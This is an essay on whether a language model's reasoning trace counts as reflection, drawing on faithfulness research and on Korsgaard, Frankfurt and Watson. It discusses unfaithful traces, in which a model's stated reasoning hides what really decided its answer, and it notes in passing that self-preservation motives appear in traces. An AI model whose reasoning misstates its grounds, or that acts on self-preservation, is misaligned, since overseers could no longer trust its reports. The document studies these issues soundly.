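# Whether a Language Model's Chain of Thought Counts as Reflection

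## What a reasoning trace is

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text that a large language model writes before it gives its answer. Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and they work by continuing the text they are given. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a "reasoning model" that had learned, mostly through reinforcement learning (training that rewards some outputs over others), to write a long trace when a question is hard. Other developers soon followed with similar models. In a typical trace the model restates the problem, tries an approach, checks a step, drops the approach and tries another.

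A reasoning trace looks much like deliberation, which matters for the question of what a model values. Some philosophers hold that what people really value can differ from what they happen to want. A smoker may crave a cigarette but, on reflection, wish to be rid of the craving. On this view, the smoker's real values are the ones that survive reflection. Anyone who applies this view to a language model, perhaps to find out whether the principles it professes mean anything, has to say what counts as reflection in the model. The trace is the obvious candidate because it comes before the answer and people can read it. If the trace is reflection, reading it is a way to find out what the model values. If it isn't, a value professed in the trace has no more standing than anything else the model writes, and reflection either happens elsewhere in the network or doesn't happen at all.

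### How a model produces a trace and an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes a probability for each possible next token. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, write this as P(token_i | token_1, …, token_{i−1}). In their example, a model given "To be or not to" might assign the highest probability to "be". One run of the input through all the network's layers to get these probabilities is called a forward pass. The software then picks the most likely token or draws one at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence, and runs the same network on the longer sequence, so each new token takes one forward pass.

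A reasoning model produces its whole response by repeating this step. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, a trace can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. When the trace is finished, the same network generates the answer, also one token at a time, with the question and the whole trace as its input.

An example in *Thinking*, a documentation page from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, shows why writing out steps helps. Claude is asked for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. Its displayed reasoning computes 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147, then 462 = 3 × 147 + 21, then 147 = 7 × 21 + 0, so the answer is 21. Once "147" is in the text, every later pass can read it. Without the trace, the network would have to do all three divisions in a single pass, with a fixed number of layers. Millière and Buckner report that some problems are inherently serial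 and can't be solved in a single forward pass, but can be solved by a model that writes out a chain of thought. Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, describe the text as a scaffold, in which the model writes a step and then builds on it.

Højer (2025) points out in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* that if the software always picks the most likely token, and "sat" is the most likely token after "The cat", the model produces the same text whether the prompt is "The cat" or "The cat sat". Each pass depends only on the text so far, whoever wrote it. (In practice the software stores intermediate results from earlier passes to save time, but those too depend only on the text.) So a model keeps no separate record of having written its trace. If an experimenter pastes in a sentence the model didn't write, the next pass processes it in the same way as the sentences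 around it, though the model may have given it a low probability. Much of what researchers know about traces comes from experiments that rely on this.

### Text, internal states and extra computation

*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) distinguishes three things people may mean when they say that a model "reasons", and labels them S, Z and B. S is the content of the written text, which in the example above is the three lines of division. Z is the path of the network's internal states, the long lists of numbers it passes from layer to layer, to the extent that they carry intermediate commitments toward an answer. For example, the states might already encode "21" before the text contains it. B is extra serial computation. Each token in the trace requires another forward pass, so a model that writes a thousand tokens before answering has had a thousand more passes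 than one that answers at once, whatever the tokens are.

A model's text, its internal states and the number of passes it makes are easy to confuse because ordinary experiments change all three. Telling a model to think step by step makes the text longer, changes the sequence of internal states and adds passes. If the model then scores better on a mathematics test, any of the three could explain the improvement. Wang's default view, which he says further evidence could overturn, is that the internal states are mainly responsible for the reasoning and that the text reveals them only partly.

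The vocabulary is ambiguous. Wei and colleagues popularized the term "chain of thought" in 2022 and defined it as "a series of intermediate natural language reasoning steps that lead to the final output". LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, observe that Wei and colleagues expressly left open whether the network was "actually" reasoning, yet said in their title that their method "elicits reasoning". LaCroix and his co-authors think the field benefits from this double meaning because the everyday sense attracts attention and researchers can retreat to the technical sense when criticized. Højer goes further and argues that "reasoning" has become a name for a format of output, whatever process produces it. Kempt and Lavie disagree, arguing that a model that writes out steps, tests them and corrects itself is reasoning, though in a limited and brittle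 way, and that having learned this by imitating human reasoners does not count against it.

Part of this dispute is about what counts as reasoning. Millière and Buckner describe a range of views. On the most demanding, held by the philosopher Paul Boghossian, a thinker infers a conclusion only if the thinker takes the premises to support it. On the least demanding, a system reasons when it moves from one representation to the next by general procedures that work on any subject, so animals can reason and much human reasoning is unconscious. A person can ask whether a model reflects without settling this dispute, but has to specify what the question is about. The claim that "the model reflected before it answered" may be about the text, the internal states or only the extra forward passes, and evidence for the claim in one sense may not be evidence for it in another.

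### Faithful traces and plausible ones

Suppose an experimenter asks a model which of four drugs, labelled A to D, a doctor should try first for a certain patient. The model answers A. The experimenter then adds a sentence to the prompt saying that a professor of medicine favours C, and the model answers C. The trace for this second answer discusses the patient's age, kidney function and other medicines and concludes that C suits this patient best, without mentioning the professor.

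One pair of runs would prove little, since random token sampling can change an answer. But if the model answers A in nearly every run without the sentence and C in nearly every run with it, the experimenter knows that the sentence made the difference, even without looking inside the network. The switch need not be foolish, since a sensible student might also defer to a professor. But someone who read only the trace would be misled about why the model chose C.

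A trace is *plausible* if it reads like a good explanation of the answer, and *faithful* if it reflects what produced the answer. A reader can judge plausibility from the text alone, but judging faithfulness requires comparing the trace with something outside it, such as the runs without the professor.

Researchers define a faithful trace differently. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide for people who run experiments on AI reasoning, calls a trace faithful if it reflects the intermediate information the model relied on. It recommends testing this by changing the trace and seeing whether the answer changes. If the answer hardly changes, the trace is weak evidence about the model's underlying computation. *ReFIne* (2025), which presents a method for training more trustworthy reasoning models, sets a stricter standard, under which the trace should state everything that influenced the solution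 and later steps should rely on what it states rather than on unstated shortcuts.

The professor trace fails the standard of *ReFIne*. Whether it meets the looser standard depends on what happened in the network, and there are at least two possibilities. The sentence about the professor may have led the model to give kidney function more weight than it otherwise would have, and the model may then have reached C through the considerations in the trace. In that case the trace reports information the model used but omits the influence of that sentence. Or the network may have settled on C as soon as it processed the sentence, and the medical paragraphs are simply the kind of text that tends to come before an answer of C. The trace could be worded identically in both cases, but the difference matters greatly for the question about reflection, because in the first case the model weighed considerations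 to reach its answer, and in the second the medical paragraphs played no part in settling it.

A faithful trace can still contain poor reasoning. If the model had written "the professor favours C, and professors are usually right" and then answered C for that reason, its trace would be faithful, but its medical reasoning would be poor. *Measuring AI Reasoning* therefore treats the validity of the steps as a separate matter. Besides omitting a consideration from its trace, a model may fail to acknowledge one that appears there and affects its answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) examines this second failure.

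### What users see

Most people who use these models never see a raw trace. When OpenAI released o1, it announced that it would not show users the chains of thought. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison quotes OpenAI's reasons as user experience, competitive advantage, and keeping the option to monitor the traces. Willison, a software developer who was unhappy with the decision, took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI did not want rivals to train their models on its traces.

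Hiding the trace has since become common. According to OpenAI's guide, developers can get a summary only if they request one. Google describes the thought summaries of its Gemini models as "synthesized versions of the model's raw thoughts". According to Anthropic's documentation, no setting returns the raw chain of thought, and a different model from the one that did the reasoning writes the summary. On Claude 5 and later models, the text field is empty unless the developer requests the summary. Models with downloadable weights are the exception, because developers who run them can see the raw trace. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* gives instructions to developers who run the company's own downloadable models.

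In the professor case, an ordinary user could not confirm that the trace never mentioned the professor, because the model that summarised it might have dropped the remark as a minor detail. Researchers who study faithfulness need the raw text, so they have to use downloadable models or work with a developer.

Whether a model can consult its earlier reasoning when a user asks it to explain an answer depends on the product. In the multi-step conversation OpenAI's guide uses as an example, the questions and answers carry over from one turn to the next, but the reasoning tokens do not. If the user then asks "Why C?", the model writes its explanation from the question and its earlier answer, without the trace. Anthropic's system gives the developer an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the developer sends back with the next message so that the server can restore the original.

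### Two meanings of "reflection"

Engineers use the word "reflection" more narrowly than philosophers do. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) defines it as examining information, evaluating the reasoning behind it and adjusting later behaviour accordingly. To measure it, the researchers gave models chains of thought that led to wrong answers, added the word "Wait," and checked whether the model recovered. Some of these chains were the model's own failed attempts, and others came from another source and contained deliberate errors. In one example, a model has to find the input that makes a short program print a certain string, and it wrongly gives the string itself. After "Wait," it continues "I think I got it wrong" and finds the right input.

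The researchers tested 40 model snapshots, saved at different stages of early training, on six sets of problems, for 240 combinations. They found at least one recovery from someone else's errors in 231 combinations, and at least one recovery from the model's own errors in 154. One success in a whole set of problems was enough, which is a low bar. They also counted any correct answer after a faulty chain as reflection, even when the model never mentioned the fault, so a model that ignored the chain and solved the problem from scratch would pass.

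Reflection of this kind checks work against a standard set by the task, such as whether a sum is correct or a program prints the right string. Theories of real values rely on a different kind of reflection, in which an agent notices that a motive is moving it and asks whether to act on it. In the professor case, a model could recheck the patient's kidney function and correct a mistake without asking whether a professor's opinion should decide the matter. Even a trace that included this question would not be enough to show the second kind of reflection, because the theories also set conditions on what the agent knows about its motives, what stand it takes on them, and how its thinking affects what it then does.

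## The conditions that theories of reflection set

Christine Korsgaard, an American philosopher in the tradition of Immanuel Kant, gives one of the best-known accounts of reflection on one's own motives in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). She starts from the structure of the human mind to explain why moral claims have authority over people who would rather ignore them. In her view, an animal attends to the world and acts on whatever desire it has, while people can also attend to the desire itself. This gives them some distance from the desire, so they can ask whether it is a reason to act.

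Korsgaard thinks that someone who steps back from an impulse and asks whether to act on it needs an answer before she can go ahead. She uses the word "reason" for an impulse that survives this scrutiny. Approving one's own motive in this way is *reflective endorsement*. She holds that our knowledge of our own mental states is no more certain than our knowledge of anything else, so her account does not assume that people see clearly into their own minds.

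### A lawyer and two wills

In one of Korsgaard's examples, a lawyer's rich client has died and left his money to medical research. Going through his papers, the lawyer finds a later will, also valid, that leaves everything to a nephew who will spend it on beer and comic books. She could easily suppress it, and she wants to.

Korsgaard makes this lawyer a follower of David Hume, who held that we disapprove of injustice because unjust acts generally do harm. The lawyer disapproves of destroying wills, but she sees that her disapproval comes from the usual effects of such acts and that this one would do only good. She sets the disapproval aside, and the thought of doing good moves her instead. But she can step back from that thought too, and ask why usefulness should count as a reason. Korsgaard argues that once reflection starts, something has to end it.

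Korsgaard's own way of ending it comes from Kant. The lawyer states her impulse as a maxim, which includes both the act and its purpose: "I will destroy this will so that the money goes to medical research." She then asks whether she could will the maxim as a law. Korsgaard explains this test with a case from Plato. It is wrong to keep someone else's weapon because you want it, but right to keep it because the owner has gone mad and may hurt someone. The act is the same in both cases, so whether the maxim is good depends on how the act and the purpose fit together.

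Which people the law covers depends on what Korsgaard calls a person's *practical identity*, "a description under which you value yourself". People value themselves as parents, friends, citizens or members of a religion, and usually as several of these at once. Someone whose law covers only her own interests over her whole life is an egoist. Korsgaard does not take the lawyer's case this far, but suppose the lawyer values herself as someone to whom clients can entrust their affairs. She cannot will that lawyers destroy valid wills whenever they prefer another heir, because clients could not then entrust their affairs to lawyers. The impulse fails the test, so she has an obligation to file the will. If she valued herself only as a benefactor of the sick, the same impulse might pass.

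Korsgaard accepts that practical identities differ between people and between societies. She tries to limit the consequences by arguing that anyone who acts for reasons must value her own humanity, because the need for reasons, which all human beings share, makes her other identities matter.

### Five conditions

The example involves five requirements that philosophers do not always separate, though any one of them can fail while the other four hold. The lawyer has to notice her wish to help the researchers before she can question it. She has to decide for or against acting on it, and her decision has to affect whether the will reaches the court. The decision should also depend on the facts of the case, and it should be her own.

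The *awareness condition* is that the reflecting agent knows which motives are moving it. Suppose the lawyer files the will out of respect for her client's wishes, and knows that she does. She also dislikes the director of the research institute, and this dislike contributes to her decision without her knowing it. She has reflected on one motive and missed another. Her failure has to be partial, because a lawyer who knew none of her motives would have nothing to endorse or reject.

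The *endorsement condition* requires the agent to take a stand for or against those motives. Suppose a lawyer knows that she wants to help the researchers. She works out how much they would gain and how likely she is to get caught, and destroys the will because on balance that is what she most wants to do. Her thinking is careful and determines what she does, but she never asks whether, in this case, she should act on her wish to help.

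The *efficacy condition* is that the reflection helps to settle the conclusion and does not merely accompany it. Another lawyer files every will on the day she finds it, out of long habit. She is already walking to the court when she thinks it over and approves of what she is doing, and she would have kept walking if she had disapproved. Her habit is not blind, since a suspicious signature would have stopped her, but her reflection has no effect. The condition says "helps to settle" because people often fail to do what they have decided is right. Korsgaard allows for this by holding that reflection has authority over us, which is why we feel guilt when we ignore it, but not irresistible power.

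The *responsiveness condition* is that the conclusion would change if the reasons changed. A lawyer is about to burn a will when she remembers her resolution always to carry out a client's latest document. She asks herself whether she still stands by it, decides that she does, and files the will. Without this reflection she would have burned it. But she applies the resolution so rigidly that she would also have filed a will she knew was forged, so her reflection does not meet the condition.

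The *authorship condition* requires the conclusion to be the agent's own, not something that others produced in the agent. Suppose the nephew hired a hypnotist who gave the lawyer a deep devotion to the last wishes of the dead. She knows that this devotion motivates her, but not where it came from. She approves of it and acts on it, and she would drop the matter if the will turned out to be a forgery. She meets the other four conditions, yet her decision seems to be more the nephew's than her own.

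### Which theories need which conditions

Philosophers of agency rely on these conditions to different degrees, partly because they are explaining different things. Harry Frankfurt, writing about free will, stresses endorsement, as Korsgaard does. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, writing about moral responsibility, stress responsiveness. Richard Moran, writing about self-knowledge, stresses the special authority with which people speak about their own minds. Michael Bratman, writing about intention and planning, focuses mainly on what makes an action the agent's own.

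| Philosopher | Central idea | Condition stressed | What the theory can do without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korsgaard | An impulse is a reason if it passes a test drawn from the agent's practical identity | Endorsement | Certain knowledge of one's own mind |
| Frankfurt | A person's will is her own if she wants the desire that moves her to be the one that does | Endorsement | Any particular history behind the desire |
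| Fischer and Ravizza | A person is responsible if the process behind her action is her own and responds to reasons | Responsiveness | Reflection before each action |
| Moran | A person can speak with authority about her attitudes because she makes up her mind about them | Awareness, of a first-person kind | Inner observation of those attitudes |
| Bratman | An action is the agent's own if it follows her lasting policies about what to treat as a reason | Authorship | A self over and above her plans and policies |

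Each theory sets more than one condition. Fischer and Ravizza also require that the process behind the action be the agent's own. Korsgaard's idea that people give laws to themselves is as much about authorship as about endorsement.

In *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency*, Bratman (2000) says a theory of action has to account for the fact that human agents reflect on their motives, make plans and policies in advance, and see themselves as lasting through time. He connects these three features through self-governing policies, which are standing commitments about how much weight to give a certain kind of desire in deliberation. The lawyer might have a policy of giving no weight to her own opinion of the heirs.

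Bratman needs policies because a desire about one's desires is itself a desire, and it is not obvious why it should represent the agent's own view when other desires do not. A policy connects what the lawyer decided years ago with what she does today and what she expects to do next year. On a view of personal identity that goes back to John Locke, such psychological connections are part of what makes her the same person throughout. But planning alone does not seem to be enough for authorship. An addict who hates his addiction may still plan carefully how to get the drug. Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking*, uses this case to argue that someone can act on stable intentions without the action being attributable to him. Bratman could reply that the addict's policies give no weight to the desire his plans serve.

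A single reasoning trace could not show that a language model has policies in this sense, because a policy covers many occasions and a trace covers only one question. A researcher would have to check whether the model gives the same considerations the same weight in separate conversations, and then ask what preserves the commitment between them. The obvious candidate is the trained network, which stays the same between conversations, so on Bratman's theory it matters a great deal whether the results of training can be the model's own.

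### Which conditions are in dispute

Philosophers dispute the awareness condition. Ambardekar (2024), in *On The Epistemic Value of Reflection*, compares two detectives who both believe that the butler committed a murder. The first asks himself whether he has good reasons for the belief and is satisfied when he finds some circumstantial evidence, unaware that racial hatred sustains his belief. The second doesn't know why he came to suspect the butler either, but he asks whether the butler did it. He goes through the evidence again, realizes that the butler's employer planted some of it, and corrects his belief without finding out where it came from. Ambardekar concludes that reflection can improve our beliefs even if we can't identify what produced them, but accepts that reflection has to influence the belief, which is a version of the efficacy condition.

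This argument holds for detectives because there is a murderer to find, and the evidence points to him whatever the detective's motives are. When someone reflects on their values, however, the motive itself is under review. A detective can solve the case without learning that he is prejudiced, but he can't decide whether to disown a prejudice he doesn't know he has. An account of real values must therefore require at least some awareness of one's motives, even if an account of reliable belief need not.

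Ambardekar also counts any reasoning about whether one claim supports another as reflection. A juror who asks whether the evidence supports a guilty verdict is reflecting in his sense, even if she never thinks about her own state of mind. Much of the checking in reasoning traces is reflection in this sense.

The endorsement condition raises a different problem. *Universality and the Reflective Self* (Nagel, 1996), a commentary on Korsgaard's lectures, asks why the reflective self has to decide anything, rather than passively observe what the unreflective self believes and does. Korsgaard's answer is that a person who reflects still has to act. If she simply follows her strongest desire, she is treating that desire as a reason, and so has committed herself to a principle about what counts as a reason. Even the lawyer who destroyed the will because she most wanted to has therefore endorsed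 something. But the argument depends on how a choice appears to the person making it, and Korsgaard admits that from outside it may look as if the strongest desire simply caused the action. Extending the argument to a language model would first require showing that the model has a point of view from which it chooses.

Reflection can also end in endorsing a first response unchanged. Byrd's *Reflective Reasoning & Philosophy* describes reflection as stepping back from a first response and consciously reconsidering it. Someone deciding how much to give to charity may think of an amount, ask whether it is enough and whether she can afford it, and keep it. She has reflected as much as someone who changes the amount. A test that counts corrected answers, like the one Essential AI's researchers used, therefore misses reflection that confirms a first answer.

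Responsiveness, by contrast, does not require reflection. Hilary Kornblith, the philosopher whose doubts about reflection prompted Ambardekar's paper, distinguishes being sensitive to reasons from thinking of them as reasons. His examples include the plover, a bird that pretends to have a broken wing, and chimpanzees that fish for termites. He holds that these animals combine information in ways that show sensitivity to reasons, although they cannot reflect on their own thinking. Smithies reports these examples in *Reflection On* and agrees with Kornblith's conclusion. If Kornblith is right, an experiment in which a model changes its answer when the evidence changes would show that the model meets only the responsiveness condition, one of the five, which a plover might also meet.

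### Kornblith's challenge

In *On Reflection* (2012), Kornblith argues that philosophers expect far too much of reflection, which is a psychological process that can go wrong like any other. He finds this mistake in theories of knowledge, reasoning, free will and morality, where philosophers notice that an ordinary belief or desire may be faulty, or not truly the person's own, and appeal to reflection to fix the problem. He cites experiments in which people misidentify the causes of their own choices and become more confident in their mistakes after thinking about them. He suspects that reflection seems special only because we look at it from the inside, while we look at our other mental processes from the outside, where we can see their flaws.

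Kornblith also has a logical argument. Suppose that a belief is justified only if the person has reflected on it and found it well supported. That finding is itself a belief. If it needs no justification, it is unclear why the original belief needed any. If it does, the person has to reflect on it too, which produces another belief that needs justification. As he puts it, "No amount of reflective scrutiny is enough." The same problem arises for desires. If the lawyer's wish to file the will is truly hers only because she endorses it, something must make her endorsement truly hers, and a further endorsement would raise the same question.

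Smithies replies that nobody has to carry out this endless scrutiny. On his view, a belief is justified if it *could* survive reflection by an ideally rational counterpart of the believer who has the same evidence. A child's belief that there is a dog in the garden can be justified even if the child is unable to reflect, because the evidence supports it. Smithies contrasts this with the philosopher Laurence BonJour's case of Norman, who has reliable clairvoyant powers but no evidence that he has them, and who suddenly forms a true belief that the President is in New York. Norman's belief would not survive ideal reflection, because he would see that he has no grounds for it.

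This reply stops the regress, but only by making actual reflection unnecessary. Applied to a language model, it implies that what matters is whether the basis on which the model reached its answer would hold up under ideal scrutiny. A model could meet that condition without writing a trace, and even an excellent trace would not guarantee that it did. Smithies also concedes that his account is partly circular, since it explains justified belief in terms of justified reflection. He thinks Korsgaard cannot accept this circularity, because she wants to explain where standards come from. She appeals to a person who keeps asking until she reaches an answer no one could deny. Smithies objects that someone who reasons badly can keep asking indefinitely without reaching the right standards.

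Another answer is that reflecting on one's reasons is often a way of choosing them. According to Ambardekar, some philosophers, including Moran, hold that when a person sincerely says "I think this because of that", saying so can make "that" her reason. If so, deciding and endorsing are the same act, and her endorsement is not a second state that needs its own approval. This fits ordinary decisions well, but it doesn't explain what moved a person before she spoke, which is what a reader of a reasoning trace usually wants to know.

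Ambardekar answers the charge that reflection is unreliable but does not address the regress. He grants, for the sake of argument, that people who reflect alone mostly confirm what they already think. But he points out that Kornblith's evidence concerns solitary reflection, and that an objection from someone else is harder to dismiss than one's own. He claims only that critics have not shown reflection among several people to be unreliable. Smithies adds some evidence that even solitary reflection can help. In a 1962 experiment, people who had to give a reason for each move did better at the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs.

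None of these replies shows that the conclusions of reflection need no further support. Theories of real values don't require this, because an agent can stand by a motive without first proving that its stand is beyond question. But if reflection is fallible, these theories need some other test of how good it must be to count, and Kornblith's challenge makes that standard hard to set.

If reflection only requires text that examines a line of thought and has some influence on the answer, reasoning traces easily qualify, but this tells us little about what the model values. If reflection requires complete knowledge of one's motives, an endorsement that is itself endorsed at every higher level, and values that no one else instilled, traces don't qualify, but neither does anyone who has misjudged their own motives or learned right from wrong from their parents.

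A useful standard lies between these, and it must be the same for people and models. A person can meet the five conditions well enough if she knows the main motives at work, takes a stand on them that affects what she does, would decide differently if the important facts were different, and has not had the result planted in her by someone who bypassed her judgement. The lawyer who weighs her wish to help the researchers, rejects it and files the will meets this standard. The lawyer who was already walking to the court when she began to reflect does not meet it, although both could give the same sincere and sensible account of what they did.

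## Second-order volition and identification

Harry Frankfurt's version of the endorsement condition is more precise than Korsgaard's and easier to apply to a piece of text. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), he argues that persons differ from other creatures with desires in how their desires are arranged. On his account, members of another species could be persons and some human beings might not be, so it doesn't exclude a language model from the start. Watson's *Free Agency* (1975), which he reprinted with Frankfurt's essay in his anthology *Free Will* (1982), raises an objection that Frankfurt was still trying to answer in 1992.

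### Three addicts

A *first-order desire* is a desire to do something or not to do it. Frankfurt uses "desire" broadly enough that someone can want to do a thing without feeling anything about it, without knowing that he wants it, and even while believing that he doesn't. People usually have many first-order desires at once. Frankfurt calls the one that moves a person to act, or would move him if he acted, the person's *will*.

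A *second-order desire* is a desire about a desire. Frankfurt's example is a doctor who treats drug addicts and thinks he would help them more if he knew what their craving was like. He wants to want the drug, but he has no wish to take it and may even arrange things so that he can't. A *second-order volition* is a desire for a particular desire to be one's will, the desire that moves one to act. For example, a man may want to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work. He gets what he wants only if that desire leads him to concentrate.

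Frankfurt compares three addicts with the same physical addiction. The *unwilling addict* hates his addiction. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to win, but everything he tries fails. He has sided with one desire against the other, which Frankfurt calls *identification*, so he can truthfully say that the force that makes him take the drug is not his own. The *wanton* addict may have the same conflicting desires, but he has no view about which should win. He has no second-order volitions, so for Frankfurt he isn't a person. The *willing addict* is delighted with his addiction and would try to revive the craving if it faded. He would take the drug whatever he thought of his craving, but Frankfurt holds that he takes it of his own free will, because the craving moves him partly because he wants it to.

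Frankfurt says that a wanton may have excellent rational faculties and deliberate at length about how to get what he wants, but he never considers whether he wants his desires to move him. An addict could write out an ingenious plan for getting the drug, with dead ends, corrections and a final check, and still be a wanton. Likewise, a model could be a wanton even if its trace contains a great deal of checking and backtracking.

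### Watson's objection and Frankfurt's answers

Watson objects that a second-order desire is only another desire, a difficulty that Bratman's policies are meant to meet. The unwilling addict has three desires where the wanton has two, and he might be as indifferent to the third as the wanton is to the others. Watson describes such a person as a wanton about his second-order desires. Appealing to a third-order desire would only start the regress that Kornblith describes.

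Frankfurt anticipated this regress in 1971. He answered that when a person identifies *decisively* with a desire, the commitment settles the question at every higher order. Watson objects that this is arbitrary if it only means refusing to ask about higher orders. If it means more than that, he argues, then the commitment gives the desire its authority, and the orders of desire are irrelevant.

Watson prefers to distinguish wanting from valuing. His example is a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. The player sees nothing good in doing this, not even a slight good that other considerations outweigh. A person's values, for Watson, are the principles and ends that he would state in a calm moment, without deceiving himself, as part of a good and defensible life. People usually begin by asking which action is most worth taking, rather than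 which of their desires they want to act on. Once they have judged that an action is worth taking, they also want the desire to do it to prevail, so the second-order volition comes from the judgement.

*Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* (Peeters, 2016) traces how Frankfurt changed his account of identification more than once. In *Identification and Wholeheartedness*, Frankfurt admitted that his talk of decisive commitment had been obscure, and he compared reviewing one's desires to checking a sum. Someone who has checked a sum and has no reason to expect a different result can stop without being arbitrary, although he could check again. Similarly, a person can stop reviewing a desire when he finds no conflict and expects none, and his decision to stop makes the desire his own.

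By *The Faintest Passion* (1992), Frankfurt thought that this did not stop the regress either. He now explained identification as *satisfaction*, meaning the absence of any tendency to alter one's psychological condition. An absence is not a further desire, so nothing has to endorse it. Peeters objects that this account is too passive to fit Frankfurt's own picture of persons as active. *The Passivity of Self-Satisfaction* is more sympathetic and argues that critics often miss Frankfurt's aim, which was to show how people avoid being passive about what they care about. But it faults him for neglecting the role of language and interpretation in our inner lives. This gap matters when we apply his theory to written reasoning, since he says little about what difference it makes to put a stand into words.

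Satisfaction also looks far too easy for a language model to achieve. A trained network has no tendency to alter itself between conversations, so on a literal reading every model is satisfied with everything it does, and the same is true of a stone. Frankfurt's later work, *Taking Ourselves Seriously* (2005), offers a way to avoid this result. It describes accepting one's own motives, whether gladly or out of weary resignation, as the normal condition of a human mind. It still treats animals and small children as wantons, because they never step back from their impulses. Acceptance therefore seems to count only in an agent that can step back from its motives and could have objected to them.

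The same lectures describe *wholeheartedness*, in which what a person does, the desire that moves him and the desire he wants to move him all agree, with no conflict at any level. Frankfurt thinks that nobody could have more freedom than this. Feldman and Hazlett, in *In Defense of Ambivalence*, doubt that wholeheartedness is an ideal, citing cases in which ambivalence is good for the person who has it. They may well be right. It is harder to say what a divided person really values when the conflict is among his second-order desires. In 1971 Frankfurt thought that someone in this state was in danger of having no second-order volition at all.

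### Three traces about one prescription

In the professor example, the model switches from drug A to drug C when the prompt includes a medical professor's opinion favouring C. With that opinion in the prompt, the model might write one of three traces.

In the *subject-matter trace*, the model writes only about the patient: "She is 74 and her kidneys are weak. A could build up in her blood. C would not, and it suits her other medicines. C."

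In the *evidence trace*, the model writes: "A professor of medicine favours C. A specialist is more likely than I am to be right about this, and nothing in the record rules C out. C."

In the *rejection trace*, the model writes: "I am leaning towards C because a professor favours it. I don't want to choose a drug out of deference. Going by the record, A is better, so I choose A."

A wanton could produce the subject-matter trace, which is deliberation about how to reach a goal. The evidence trace is more informative because it includes what made the difference to the answer, the professor's opinion. But the model treats that opinion as evidence about which drug is best, and doesn't treat its own tendency to follow professors as something to accept or refuse. It treats the tendency that way only in the rejection trace, where it describes a motive, states that it doesn't want that motive to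 decide the answer, and sides with another. That trace has the form of the unwilling addict's volition. If the model instead declared itself glad to let professors decide, the trace would have the form of the willing addict's volition.

The model has to reject the inclination, not just the professor's opinion. If it had written that her opinion counts for little because she had never seen the patient, it could also have reached A. But it would have done so by weighing evidence, as in the evidence trace, with a different result.

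Watson would sort the three traces differently. If valuing is first of all about what to do, the subject-matter trace could express a value, such as concern for the patient's safety, without mentioning the model's motives. This seems right, since a doctor who chooses the safest drug without thinking about her own psychology certainly has values. But Watson also holds that if someone is never inclined to act on a supposed value, it isn't his value. Only the sentence about the professor changed, so concern for the patient can't fully explain the switch to C, whatever the trace contains.

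But a model that writes the subject-matter trace need not be a wanton. Frankfurt allows that people often form second-order volitions without forethought. Some people, for example, are naturally kind when they want to be, without having to think about it. Of the three traces, only the rejection trace contains a sign of identification in its wording, but the lack of one in the other two proves little.

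### What the form leaves out

The sentences in the rejection trace are weak evidence of a second-order volition. Models learn from human writing, which includes many examples of people disowning their own motives, so a model could produce these sentences just because people write such things. For the sentences to express a second-order volition, two further things have to be true of the model.

The model must have the inclination it rejects. Frankfurt points out that wanting a desire to be one's will entails already having that desire. The unwilling addict can't want his desire to refrain to win unless he has that desire, and he can't struggle against a craving he lacks. So in the rejection trace the model must lean towards C because of the professor, and must also have some tendency to go by the patient's record. An experimenter could test for the lean towards C by making the model answer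 immediately, without a trace, both with and without the professor's opinion. If it answers A both times, the rejection trace probably describes an inclination the model didn't have.

The model might also lean towards C for another reason. Perhaps it favours whichever drug the prompt mentions last, and would have leaned the same way if C had been picked by a child or a coin toss. The model would then be rejecting deference when deference did not cause its leaning. Whether models can identify the causes of their own leanings is an empirical question.

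The rejection must also work against the inclination, though it doesn't have to win. The unwilling addict loses every time, and Frankfurt still credits him with a second-order volition, so a model that writes the rejection and answers C anyway might be in his position. But the addict also shows where he stands by continuing to try to get free. In the 2005 lectures, Frankfurt holds that people escape responsibility for a lingering inclination by renouncing it and struggling conscientiously to keep it from affecting what they do. The only evidence of the model's stand may be a few sentences.

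At a minimum, the rejection should make C less likely than it would otherwise be. This is easier to study in a model than in an addict, because an experimenter can run the same prompt hundreds of times and detect an effect even if the model still usually answers C. Suppose the model answers C in 95 runs out of 100 without the rejecting sentences and in 70 with them. The rejection then makes the model less likely to act on the inclination, although it usually still does. If the figure stays at 95, the rejection only accompanies the answer. This could well happen, since researchers have found that self-preservation motives written into a trace barely affect the model's decisions. Even a drop to 70 needs a control, because the rejection trace also contains the claim that A is better, and that claim could cause the drop without the sentence about deference.

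Peeters reports another worry, which the philosopher David Velleman raised against Frankfurt. Velleman thinks that a person who identifies with some of his motives and disowns others may be deceiving himself by mistaking an ideal image for what he is. His example is Freud's patient the "Rat Man", who both loved and hated his father, acknowledged only the love, and fell ill. Frankfurt replied that repression hides a motive from consciousness and identification does not. This is a fair reply about people who remain aware of the disowned motive. But a model that has learned to sound independent-minded might write the rejection trace because it suits that image, whether or not it defers to professors. One way to tell such a trace from a real rejection is to test whether the model has the inclination and what effect rejecting it has.

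### Whether a model has desires at all

So far the argument has assumed that a model can have inclinations in a sense that matters to Frankfurt. His broad use of "desire" makes this easier to accept, since it requires neither feeling nor awareness. Watson remarks that to say someone wants a thing is to say that he is disposed to try to get it. *Dispositional* views of this kind hold that a desire is a tendency to act in certain ways in certain circumstances, regardless of what, if anything, it feels like to have it.

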